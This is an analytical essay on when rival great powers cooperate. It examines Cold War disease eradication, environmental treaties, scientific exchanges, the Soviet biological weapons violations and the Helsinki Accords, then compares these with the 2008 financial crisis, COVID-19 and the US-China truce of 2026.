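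The polio work appears to have begun during a thaw in relations, although Jones places it in "a particularly intense period of the early Cold War" and treats it as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on disease. Chumakov arrived for the first visit six months after the Geneva summit of July 1955, the high point of the first thaw. The superpowers' first postwar exchanges of scientists took place in 1956, Physics Today reported in March 1988. They followed talks at Geneva on increasing contacts, which also led to a general exchange agreement in January 1958, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Newsday also credits the thaw after Stalin's death with making the polio work possible.

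Jones is right about the later period. The polio work continued after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, and the largest trials coincided with the Berlin dispute and the U-2 affair. Hungarian children were among those vaccinated. A study would count the trials as cooperation during hostility if it recorded only when they took place, but as a product of détente if it recorded only when the contacts began.

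### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox began with a Soviet proposal. In May 1958, the deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease everywhere. The Soviet Union had eliminated it at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of vaccine annually. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, describes the proposal as an attempt to take the initiative in world health from the United States, which was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria.

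The assembly approved the idea, but the United States didn't support it. For several years the program had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for much of the developing world. The thaw of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, didn't immediately change this. President Johnson endorsed eradication in May 1965, two months after the first American combat troops landed in Vietnam. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and Johnson wanted to show that the United States cared about poor countries. The State Department was still uneasy in 1966, when it told American delegates to support a budget for smallpox eradication without openly supporting eradication.

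The United States also had a financial reason to join. It was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, and its contribution to the global campaign eventually totaled about $32 million, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. It could therefore recover that contribution within about two years of ending routine vaccination. Because the return was so large, free riding was less of a problem than it usually is in public health.

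From 1967 the WHO ran an intensified campaign against smallpox that combined American money and staff with Soviet vaccine. The campaign used about 2 billion doses, of which the Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion, mostly as direct gifts to the countries that needed them. It cost $98 million in total. The campaign began by trying to vaccinate everyone, but soon switched to finding each outbreak early and vaccinating the people around it.

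Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to run the program and objected when the job went to an American, Donald Henderson. A year later the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him. Henderson was careful to credit the Soviet Union for proposing the program. When some of the Soviet vaccine was substandard, he raised the matter privately.

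The smallpox eradication campaign continued through the Vietnam War, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and several civil wars. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia, which the Soviet Union was arming.

Manela thinks that the superpowers' competition for influence in the developing world helped to produce their collaboration on eradicating smallpox. American officials told domestic audiences that health aid would stop the spread of communism. Rivalry could help because the main beneficiaries were other countries, and each superpower could win their gratitude without the other losing anything important. Neither good relations nor sudden fear explains the eradication very well. The superpowers had already eliminated the disease at home, and no major outbreak pushed them into acting together.

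But joint work on smallpox didn't stop the Soviet Union from preparing to use the disease against its partner. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, said after defecting that the military had kept a stockpile of smallpox virus during these years.

### The science agreements of 1972

No formal US-Soviet agreement supported the smallpox campaign. In the early 1970s, Kissinger made such agreements a centerpiece of détente, and the two governments signed eleven on science and technology. One of the first, signed in May 1972, covered the environment. It set up a joint committee and renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice, according to the text in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty*.

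The environmental agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the committee didn't meet for almost six years. Specialists continued to travel. In *U.S.-USSR Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, Waxmonsky (1988) put the number exchanged at about 2,200 over eight years. He managed the American side of the program and had an interest in showing that it was active, and it is unclear from his total how many traveled during the worst years.

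Reagan called for more exchanges in June 1984, and the joint environmental committee arranged to meet again in Moscow in November 1985. Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, expected the Soviets to propose joint research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. In a letter in the Reagan Library's *U.S.-USSR Joint Committee on Cooperation in Environmental Protection* (2022), he asked the White House how to respond. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, wanted close control of the meeting because it would fall just before or during the first Reagan-Gorbachev summit. Climate scientists had already discussed the physics of smoke under the agreement, but nuclear winter was also an argument against nuclear weapons, so it was difficult to keep the subject separate from the politics of nuclear weapons.

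Johnson proposed the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1966 as part of an effort to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It would use mathematical models to study problems common to industrial countries, such as pollution and energy supply. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, describes six years of negotiation. The Soviets skipped a planning meeting in England in June 1968, objecting that the hosts had invited West Germans but no East Germans. The invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later had no evident effect on the talks.

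Brooks and McDonald (1997) explain that the founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) made scientific organizations its members instead of governments, so that East and West Germany would not have to recognize each other. Twelve organizations founded IIASA in October 1972, with an American director and a Soviet chairman. They had planned to put it in Britain, but chose a site near Vienna after Britain expelled a large group of Soviet officials for spying.

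The White House withdrew its support for IIASA in 1982. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, it canceled the American contribution of $2.3 million a year, which matched the Soviet one, and persuaded Britain to leave too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then raised private money to keep the United States represented. The Academy's page *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. The solution to the German problem therefore also allowed American scientists to stay in IIASA after their government stopped paying for it.

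### How far scientific exchange fell after 1980

Many other exchanges shrank. By the end of 1984, scientific exchanges had fallen to less than 20 percent of their level five years earlier, according to Physics Today. In 1983, only 26 American scientists visited the Soviet Union under the program run by the two national academies, and 13 Soviet scientists came to the United States.

According to the National Research Council, each side in the academies' exchange program sent scientists abroad for a total of 167 person-months a year in the mid-1970s, but only 50 by the early 1980s. The council attributes the drop to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. The American academy also suspended joint workshops from February 1980 until 1985 to protest the exile of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, though individual scientists could still decide for themselves whether to go on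 exchanges. Bad relations probably explain much of the decline, but some of it might have happened anyway.

The Reagan administration let its agreements with the Soviet Union on space, energy, and science and technology lapse in 1982, according to a document in the Reagan Library's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The agreements on the environment, health and artificial hearts stayed active. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the administration suspended the extension of a transportation agreement but still renewed those on housing and atomic energy.

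Fear of losing military technology explains some of these choices. Richard Perle, a senior Defense Department official, complained that the Soviets were still using docking technology they had learned from the joint Apollo-Soyuz space flight of 1975. In 1982, a panel of the American academy found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, some of it through exchange visitors with intelligence assignments, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss.

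One new channel opened because relations were so bad. After the invasion of Afghanistan, leading members of the two academies became more worried about nuclear war. In June 1981 they met to discuss regular talks on arms control, and the talks began the following January. The American academy considered them important enough to exempt from its protest over Sakharov. This is a fairly clear case of fear leading to cooperation without an improvement in relations, although the participants were scientists who couldn't commit their governments to anything.

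### Acid rain and the ozone layer

Sulfur dioxide from power stations that burn coal or oil can drift for hundreds of miles and fall as acid rain. Scandinavian lakes were losing their fish to pollution from other countries. In the 1970s Norway used the openings created by détente to build scientific ties with Eastern Europe, and these ties became a basis for negotiations, according to the historian Rachel Rothschild (her work is described in IBTimes UK's *Concerns over acid rain helped Cold War relations, historians say*). Brezhnev also wanted an all-European environmental agreement to keep détente going. IVL, a Swedish environmental institute, credits acid rain with opening a dialogue between East and West, but in Rothschild's account much of the contact came before the negotiations.

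Countries from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva on November 13, 1979, six weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The convention required little more than research and consultation. It took effect in March 1983, during one of the worst years of the Cold War, and the monitoring program that supported it kept running.

A protocol with real targets followed in July 1985. Each party had to cut its sulfur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993. The Soviet Union signed, having made the same pledge in June 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. The United States and Britain refused. Hostility doesn't explain their refusal, because many of their own allies had joined.

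The Soviet Union could keep its promise fairly cheaply. Europe's winds blow mostly from the west, so it received more sulfur from its neighbors than it sent them. It could also meet the target by cutting pollution near its western border while leaving much of the rest of the country alone. Britain was upwind of Scandinavia and would have had to pay for cleaner air in other countries. Geography and cost predict these positions better than the state of East-West relations does.

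IIASA later helped to improve the treaty. From 1983 its researchers built RAINS, a model that divided Europe into squares of 150 by 150 kilometers and estimated how cuts in each country would affect pollution across the continent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that negotiators had agreed on the 30 percent cut without such a model. An equal percentage cut is simple but wasteful, since a ton of sulfur does more damage in some places than in others, and some countries can cut it more cheaply. Negotiators used RAINS extensively for the second sulfur protocol, in 1994, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. IIASA was a product of détente, but this work began after détente had ended and the Reagan administration had stopped funding the institute.

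Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. The Soviet Union won an exception for factories already in its five-year plan and signed the protocol that December, the same month as the INF Treaty.

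Waxmonsky thought that exchanges under the environmental agreement had helped the two governments understand each other's positions on ozone. They may have, but much of the hardest bargaining was between the United States and Western Europe, which were allies, so the protocol did not depend much on the thaw during which it began.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and later amendments turned its cuts into a near-total ban. The protocol has survived worsening relations between the United States and China. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and the emissions fell again. Other countries could detect a violation without sending inspectors, as they could with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

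The table compares the US-Soviet cases.

| Case | Relations when it began | What happened when they worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1956 | Thaw | The trials grew |
| Smallpox, 1958 | Between thaws; the US joined in 1965, in a thaw strained by Vietnam | The campaign succeeded in 1977 |
| Environmental agreement, 1972 | Height of the thaw | The committee stopped meeting for almost six years, but specialists continued to travel |
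| IIASA, proposed 1966, founded 1972 | Thaw | It survived, but the US and British governments withdrew |
| Air pollution convention, 1979 | Last weeks of the thaw | It took effect in 1983, and the Soviet Union promised cuts in 1984 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Thaw | It is still in force |

Thaws seem to matter more for starting joint work than for continuing it. Officials need permission to invite a rival's scientists, but once a program exists, they have to justify losing something useful if they want to stop it. But the table includes only projects well known enough to have a documented history. Many proposals probably failed when relations were bad, and some probably failed during thaws, but a list of successes can't show which kind of failure was more common.

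### Did the joint work improve relations?

Jones argues that cooperation on disease did almost nothing to reduce tension. He points out that the Cuban missile crisis came between the polio and smallpox efforts. Later events give him some support. US forces went on high alert during the Middle East war seventeen months after the environmental agreement, and relations collapsed two years after the last case of smallpox.

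The order of events alone can't show whether cooperation improved relations, because relations might have been even worse without the joint work. It would also be unreasonable to expect a friendship between virologists to have stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba. Manela's account of the smallpox campaign suggests a better reason to doubt that it improved relations. After approving the campaign, leaders in both countries paid it little attention. This left health officials free to solve problems among themselves, but it also made the campaign unlikely to change the leaders' opinions of their rival.

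The strongest evidence for spillover comes from scientists who discussed weapons. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both blocs from 1957. At the 1964 conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defenses against missiles would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed, and Premier Kosygin rejected the same argument when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972, however, the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited these defenses.

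In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed much of this change to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and its solution. He argued that American experts first persuaded their own government that arms control could make both sides safer, then passed the idea to Soviet experts through Pugwash and similar contacts. But by 1972 the Soviets also had practical reasons to limit missile defenses. They were having trouble building a good system and feared falling behind the Americans.

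In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues more broadly that transnational groups of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy. In one of his examples, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan in 1986. Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring for decades, so allowing the sensors gave Gorbachev a way to show that he meant to be more open. The INF Treaty, with its far more intrusive inspections, followed the next year.

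Evangelista doesn't think contacts were enough by themselves. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that scientists could change policy only if the top leader was willing to listen. Velikhov had known Western physicists long before 1985, but his influence grew greatly under Gorbachev. The contacts gave Gorbachev ideas and trusted advisers once he was in power, but they didn't put him there. This is a weaker form of spillover than the one usually claimed, in which joint work makes rivals friendlier.

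Supporters of exchanges also claim that they helped change Soviet society. A secret US directive of 1956 said one purpose of scientific and cultural exchange was to encourage the Soviet Union to evolve toward a less aggressive government. According to Physics Today, the retired diplomat Yale Richmond made a strong case that exchanges had helped prepare the way for Gorbachev's reforms. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, studied at Columbia University in 1958 and later became a leading architect of those reforms. But the same exchange group included Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer who later ran operations against the United States.

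American Diplomacy's *How U.S.-Soviet Scientific and Technical Exchanges Helped End the Cold War* (2019) also credits exchanges with improving relations. It adds that Nixon and Brezhnev, and later Reagan and Gorbachev, were already trying to improve relations. Leaders who want better relations will usually expand exchanges, so exchanges should increase as relations improve, even if the exchanges have no effect.

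### The financial crisis and COVID-19

Two more recent emergencies had very different outcomes. Jones considers the response to the 2008 financial crisis probably the most developed case of great-power cooperation on a global problem. The United States made nearly $5 trillion available at home and to its allies, much of it through currency swaps between central banks, which let foreign banks borrow dollars. China announced a huge spending program in November 2008. The leading economies promised not to raise trade barriers against each other, and largely kept that promise while the danger lasted. Russia proposed to China that they work together to weaken the dollar's role as the world's main reserve currency, but China refused.

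COVID-19 threatened both China and the United States in 2020, but they blamed each other. China was slow to share information about the first cases. On January 11, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the virus's genetic sequence through an Australian colleague, which let scientists abroad start work on tests and vaccines. Chinese authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. President Trump accused China of causing the pandemic and the WHO of helping to cover it up, and in July he gave notice that the United States would leave the organization. President Biden reversed that decision in January 2021.

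The 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic both frightened the governments involved, but only the first led to cooperation, so fear alone can't explain the different outcomes. An obvious difference is the state of relations between the United States and China. In 2008, China was growing rich within the existing economic order and got on fairly well with Washington. By 2020, the two countries had been in a tariff war for two years. This comparison supports the view that good relations produce cooperation, though the emergencies also differed in other ways.

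Jones mentions two of these. The financial crisis moved very fast, and central banks could respond with technical measures that few voters noticed, so opponents at home had little time to object and politicians had little to gain by it. The pandemic, by contrast, dominated politics for two years, and leaders could easily deflect criticism of their own mistakes by blaming a foreign government.

Where an emergency starts may also matter. China resisted outside involvement during the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, when its relations with Washington were fairly good. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 came just after Russia annexed Crimea, but more than a hundred countries cosponsored an American UN resolution on the response. That outbreak was in West Africa, so no major power had to admit foreign investigators or accept blame. Jones concludes that an outbreak inside a powerful country becomes a question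 of sovereignty. The polio work is only a partial exception, because the Soviets had epidemics at home but could choose whom to invite and what to tell them.

Governments cooperated on the financial crisis even though it began in a major power, the United States. But the United States had the most money and was willing to spend it, and other governments needed dollars more than an explanation of what had gone wrong. A new disease is different because other countries need early and accurate information from the country where it started, and that country's government often wants most to hide this information.

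COVID-19 also shows that a shared danger can make relations worse. By the summer of 2020, Washington and Beijing had each closed one of the other's consulates, and many Americans blamed China for the deaths around them. Fear seems to bring rivals together only if neither side believes that the other caused the danger or is profiting from it. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both had reason to think they had come close to causing a disaster.

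### What international bodies add

Much of the lasting cooperation went through organizations that neither superpower controlled. Jones calls such a body a "cutout," a go-between that lets governments work together without dealing with each other directly. Soviet vaccine and American money could both go to the WHO's program, so neither government had to be seen helping its rival. Manela adds that the WHO could take credit for a success that neither superpower would have let the other claim.

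International bodies also have practical uses. The WHO had offices and contacts in countries that distrusted one or both superpowers, and it attracted money from many others. According to CSIS, countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union gave $28 million of the $64 million in outside contributions to the smallpox campaign. Five countries collaborated on a manual of standard methods for making and testing the vaccine, so Henderson could judge Soviet doses against a common standard instead of an American one.

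A go-between depends on the governments that use it. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission, and its budget is about the size of a large American hospital's. In early 2020 its officials tried to get more information from China without offending it. Critics thought they had praised China too much, but a public quarrel might have ended what access they had. Henderson had faced a milder form of this problem with Soviet vaccine, but he could solve it privately because Moscow wanted the campaign to succeed.

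The WHO's members adopted a new agreement on pandemics in May 2025. The United States took no part, because Trump had again given notice that it would leave the organization, and it left in January 2026. American and Chinese health officials can still talk to each other directly, but their countries no longer share membership in the WHO. The Soviet Union also walked out of the WHO during the Cold War, and the smallpox campaign began only after it came back.

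## What is the case against seeking détente?

While Soviet factories were supplying vaccine for the smallpox campaign, the Soviet military was expanding a biological weapons program that its government had promised to give up. Critics of détente think this is typical. They argue that a rival can use calmer relations to expand its influence, make promises it won't keep, settle matters without consulting the weaker countries they affect, or prepare for the next contest. Verification would mainly help with the false promises, because a rival can do the other things without breaking any agreement.

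### A rival may use the calm to expand

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union in 1981 and 1982, said that Americans saw the détente of the 1970s as an end in itself, while for Moscow it was "a tactical device" (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). In his account, Soviet leaders offered stable relations in return for Western credits and technology, but insisted on remaining free to build up their nuclear forces, wage a propaganda war and support revolutionary movements in poorer countries. According to *Richard Pipes’ advice on Russia for policymakers* (Daly, 2025), Pipes also thought Moscow sought détente whenever it was too weak to advance.

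Senator Henry Jackson, who had objected to the unequal numbers in SALT I, thought the United States was bargaining badly. "You are supposed to get something for what you give," he told an audience in Kansas in January 1976. In that speech, *America and Freedom's Future* (Jackson, 1976), he argued that Moscow already had the agreements it wanted most and would take more risks as it approached military equality. He gave Angola as the latest example. He also called Kissinger's policy "a body without a soul" because it neglected human rights. But Jackson didn't reject détente outright. A year earlier he had said that "genuine detente requires freer movement of peoples and ideas," according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* (1975).

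Critics of détente pointed mostly to three conflicts. In Angola, Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped a Marxist movement win the first phase of a civil war in 1975 and 1976. In Ethiopia, they helped another Marxist government defeat an invasion by Somalia in 1977 and 1978. The third conflict was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then, few American politicians still defended détente. President Ford had stopped using the word in March 1976. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* quotes a June 1978 speech in which President Carter complained of the "persistent and increasing military involvement" of the Soviet Union and Cuba in Africa.

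Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate SALT I, gave the most detailed reply in his history *Détente and Confrontation* (1985). He argued that both governments had continued to compete, and that each noticed the other's moves more than its own. They had promised in 1972 not to seek advantages at each other's expense, but they never agreed on what that ruled out. The United States worked to push the Soviets out of Egypt and armed two factions in Angola. South Africa invaded Angola before most Cuban troops arrived. Garthoff thought that Moscow went into Afghanistan because it feared losing a communist neighbor, and that it had no plan to continue to the Persian Gulf. *A looming China-US collision* (Camilleri, 2024) also points to American interventions in those years, including in Cambodia, Oman and Chile.

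Garthoff's evidence weakens the claim that only Moscow abused détente, but it also shows that détente did little to restrain either side in poorer countries. The Soviets chose their targets carefully. TIME's *To Rebuild the Image* observes that they moved into countries where Washington had disclaimed any interest, as Congress did with Angola in 1975. Pipes agreed that they were selective, noting that they had refused to let Mozambique join their economic bloc because they didn't think it was worth the money. If they were making decisions this way, firmer American resistance might have changed them, with or without détente.

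In *The Detente Dilemma* (1982), Kissinger defended his policy by arguing that Vietnam and Watergate had left the government too weak to resist Soviet expansion as the policy required. He complained that some of the people who called it a retreat had called it too warlike five years earlier. His claim about Vietnam and Watergate is hard to test, as he partly conceded when he wrote that "missed opportunities can never be proved."

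Pipes wanted pressure instead. He was the main author of a directive that Reagan adopted in January 1983, based on a program that included a military buildup, limits on technology sales and support for liberalization in Eastern Europe. According to Daly, Pipes later argued that the Politburo had chosen Gorbachev in response to Reagan's anticommunism. But Reagan took office in 1981, and the Politburo chose Yuri Andropov in 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko in 1984 before it turned to Gorbachev. Pressure might take several years to work, but so might a failing economy, and it's difficult to separate their effects.

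### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In 1972, the Soviet government imposed a heavy exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to leave. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with the amendment that denied normal tariffs and American government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Senator J. William Fulbright objected that it interfered in Soviet internal affairs and addressed "only one of many injustices," according to JTA's *Jackson, Fulbright in Sharp Clash over Amendment to Withhold MFN*.

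The threat worked at first. Freedman's *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* recounts that Moscow offered exemptions from the tax, then put it aside as the trade bill approached passage. But at the last minute Congress also limited credits to $300 million over four years. Soviet leaders, who had hoped for as much as $40 billion, rejected the whole trade agreement. It may therefore have failed as much because of money as because of emigration.

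The table gives the number of Jews who left. The figures for 1973 to 1975 count visas to Israel, so they differ slightly from the others.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 400 | Before the thaw of the 1970s |
| 1973 | 34,780 | Congress was debating the amendment |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passed it in December |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January |
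| 1979 | 51,320 | The two sides signed SALT II in June |
| 1984 | 896 | Relations were very bad |
| 1987 | 7,250 by early December | The INF Treaty was ready to sign |
| 1990 | 213,042 | The Cold War was ending |

Figures in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights* show that more than two-thirds of the fall in emigration between 1973 and 1975 came before the amendment became law. The Middle East war of October 1973 may also have made Israel less attractive. The amendment was in force throughout the later years, so it can't by itself explain why 51,320 people left in 1979 and only 896 in 1984. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* found that emigration mostly followed the state of relations between the two governments.

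Freedman interprets this pattern as a success for the amendment, though it also seems to support détente. In his view, Moscow let more Jews leave whenever it wanted trade benefits. Both explanations could be true, because a conditional reward only affects a government that thinks it might get it, and Soviet leaders had little reason to think so in 1984.

A sanction like the Jackson-Vanik amendment can also be hard to lift. Russia received normal tariffs from 1992, and from 1994 American presidents certified that it allowed free emigration. But Congress kept the amendment in force against Russia until December 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013). Other governments might reasonably conclude that Washington is slow to reward good behavior.

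### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the best evidence that a promise made during détente can be false. On November 25, 1969, the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons program. Britain had proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that when Washington and Moscow negotiated the final text, they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

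The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program. The work took place at 40 to 50 sites under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, and under Biopreparat, a new organization that was civilian in name only. When the convention took effect in March 1975, the program violated it.

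We still don't know why Soviet leaders did this. They may have thought that the Americans were cheating too, because until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States had a secret program. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception made no difference. The party documents he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what leaders believed in 1971.

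In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in Russia, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1980 the US government publicly asked whether the Soviets had violated a treaty, but without inspections it couldn't prove that they had. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), published in Science, settled the matter by mapping the cases and showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

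In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet institute defected to Britain and revealed much more. The following March, the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the program, and they raised it again as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The journalist David Hoffman published some of the internal records and describes Soviet leaders debating the cover-up as the protests arrived (Hoffman 2010).

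Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons program had existed and had continued until that March. Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported him as saying that Moscow had ordered the military laboratories there to close, but that he later learned the military had moved them to another region. In September 1992, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on how to provide it until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programs opened many of the civilian sites, but as of 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russia maintains that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

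Defenders of détente can reply that the problem was the biological weapons convention's lack of inspections. While Gorbachev was violating the convention and lying about it, he kept the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors watch his army destroy missiles. Pipes himself included verifiable arms control in his program for Reagan. The Soviet biological weapons program dated from 1928, so the thaw of the 1970s didn't create it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons more than two years before the convention, so the Soviets didn't use that agreement to trick it into disarming.

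Good relations between great powers may not make them honest with each other, and insisting on verification isn't always practical. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would learn the secrets of American companies and defense laboratories without catching determined cheats.

### Deals at other countries' expense

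An agreement between great powers can harm a weaker country even if both powers keep it, and verification does not prevent that harm. In 1973, the superpowers promised to consult each other when nuclear war seemed possible. This worried some West European officials, who depended on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked, because the promise seemed to make that threat less believable. Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, warned of a superpower "condominium," or joint rule. Chinese leaders suspected that the Americans were using them to get better terms from the Soviets. In October 1975, Mao complained to Kissinger that the United States was climbing on China's shoulders to reach Moscow.

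Détente between great powers can harm smaller countries. In 1971, Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. That year his army killed hundreds of thousands of people, by many estimates, in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Nixon and Kissinger refused to put serious pressure on him, partly to protect the opening to China. That opening also hurt Taiwan, which lost its UN seat in 1971 and its diplomatic relations with the United States in 1979. Congress gave Taiwan some protection with a law that commits Washington to supplying it with defensive weapons.

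In a 2026 essay in The Wire, an Indian news site, the retired police officer Safi Ahsan Rizvi argues that a similar arrangement, a "G2" of the United States and China, has arrived. He points out that a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which Washington announced in January 2026, had not reached Congress by June. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump signaled that the United States would not underwrite Taiwanese independence. He had also declined every leaders' summit of the Quad, a group that includes India, Japan and Australia, since January 2025.

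These are mostly delays and signals, and so far there is no evidence of a bargain over Taiwan. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group doubts that one is coming. In her essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), she says American security cooperation with Taiwan has accelerated under Trump. She expects Beijing to offer little for a change in American policy because it doubts any change would last. Still, a delayed arms delivery could matter a great deal to Taiwan even if nobody in Washington meant to abandon it.

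Smaller countries don't necessarily do better when great powers are hostile. Both superpowers armed factions in Angola, where civil war lasted until 2002. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute warns in the same collection that if the world splits into blocs, each power will value its clients for the damage they can do to the other side.

### What came of Helsinki

Smaller countries can also take part in détente. On August 1, 1975, thirty-three European countries, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders had wanted a European conference for years because they hoped to secure the borders that World War II had left in Eastern Europe. The signatories agreed not to change borders by force, though they could change them by peaceful agreement. In return, the Soviet bloc accepted commitments on human rights, family reunions and the flow of information. West European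 governments pushed harder for these commitments than Kissinger did.

In 1976, Jackson listed the Helsinki Final Act among the things Moscow had wanted and received. The Final Act wasn't a binding treaty and provided for no inspectors. But Soviet newspapers printed the text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to record violations. Similar groups soon formed elsewhere in the Soviet Union. In Czechoslovakia, the dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act against their own government. These violations were harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, because citizens knew when the police had refused them a visa or arrested them for owning a book.

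In September 1978, Jackson praised Orlov and the other monitors at a dinner in New York (Jackson 1978, *Remarks by Senator Henry M. Jackson*). Orlov was by then serving a seven-year sentence in a labor camp. The Moscow group disbanded in 1982, when most of its members were in prison or exile.

Defenders of détente often present the Helsinki Accords as its greatest success. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the accords' human rights commitments gave dissidents and Western governments a common standard, which helped to bring down communist rule. But the people who monitored Soviet compliance couldn't stop the government from jailing them. Their ideas, like those of the scientists who advised Gorbachev, had much more influence once a leader wanted to use them.

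The Helsinki Accords are some evidence against the assumption that calm favors dictatorships. In 1973, the physicist Andrei Sakharov warned that détente on the Kremlin's terms would leave the West facing a Soviet Union "armed to the teeth." Jain, in *Super-Power Detente. Myth and Reality*, replied that this assumed the policy would cause more disarray in the West than in the Soviet bloc, which eventually broke up.

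### A pause to prepare

Hsiao calls the present US-China arrangement a "tactical truce" that each government is using to reduce its dependence on the other before the next round of competition. Beijing has hesitated to buy advanced H200 AI chips, partly because it fears that relying on them would create a new weakness. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in the same collection that China's goal is "not reconciliation, but time." She thinks many Chinese policymakers expect competition to intensify after the November 2026 midterm elections or after Trump leaves office.

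Neither government promised at Busan to remain dependent on the other, so preparing in this way doesn't violate the truce. Pipes made a similar complaint about the 1970s, arguing that the Soviet Union had kept building while the Americans "pretty much froze" their forces. He was roughly right about the number of American missile launchers but not about warheads. The United States also used that thaw to prepare, by fitting three warheads to each Minuteman III.

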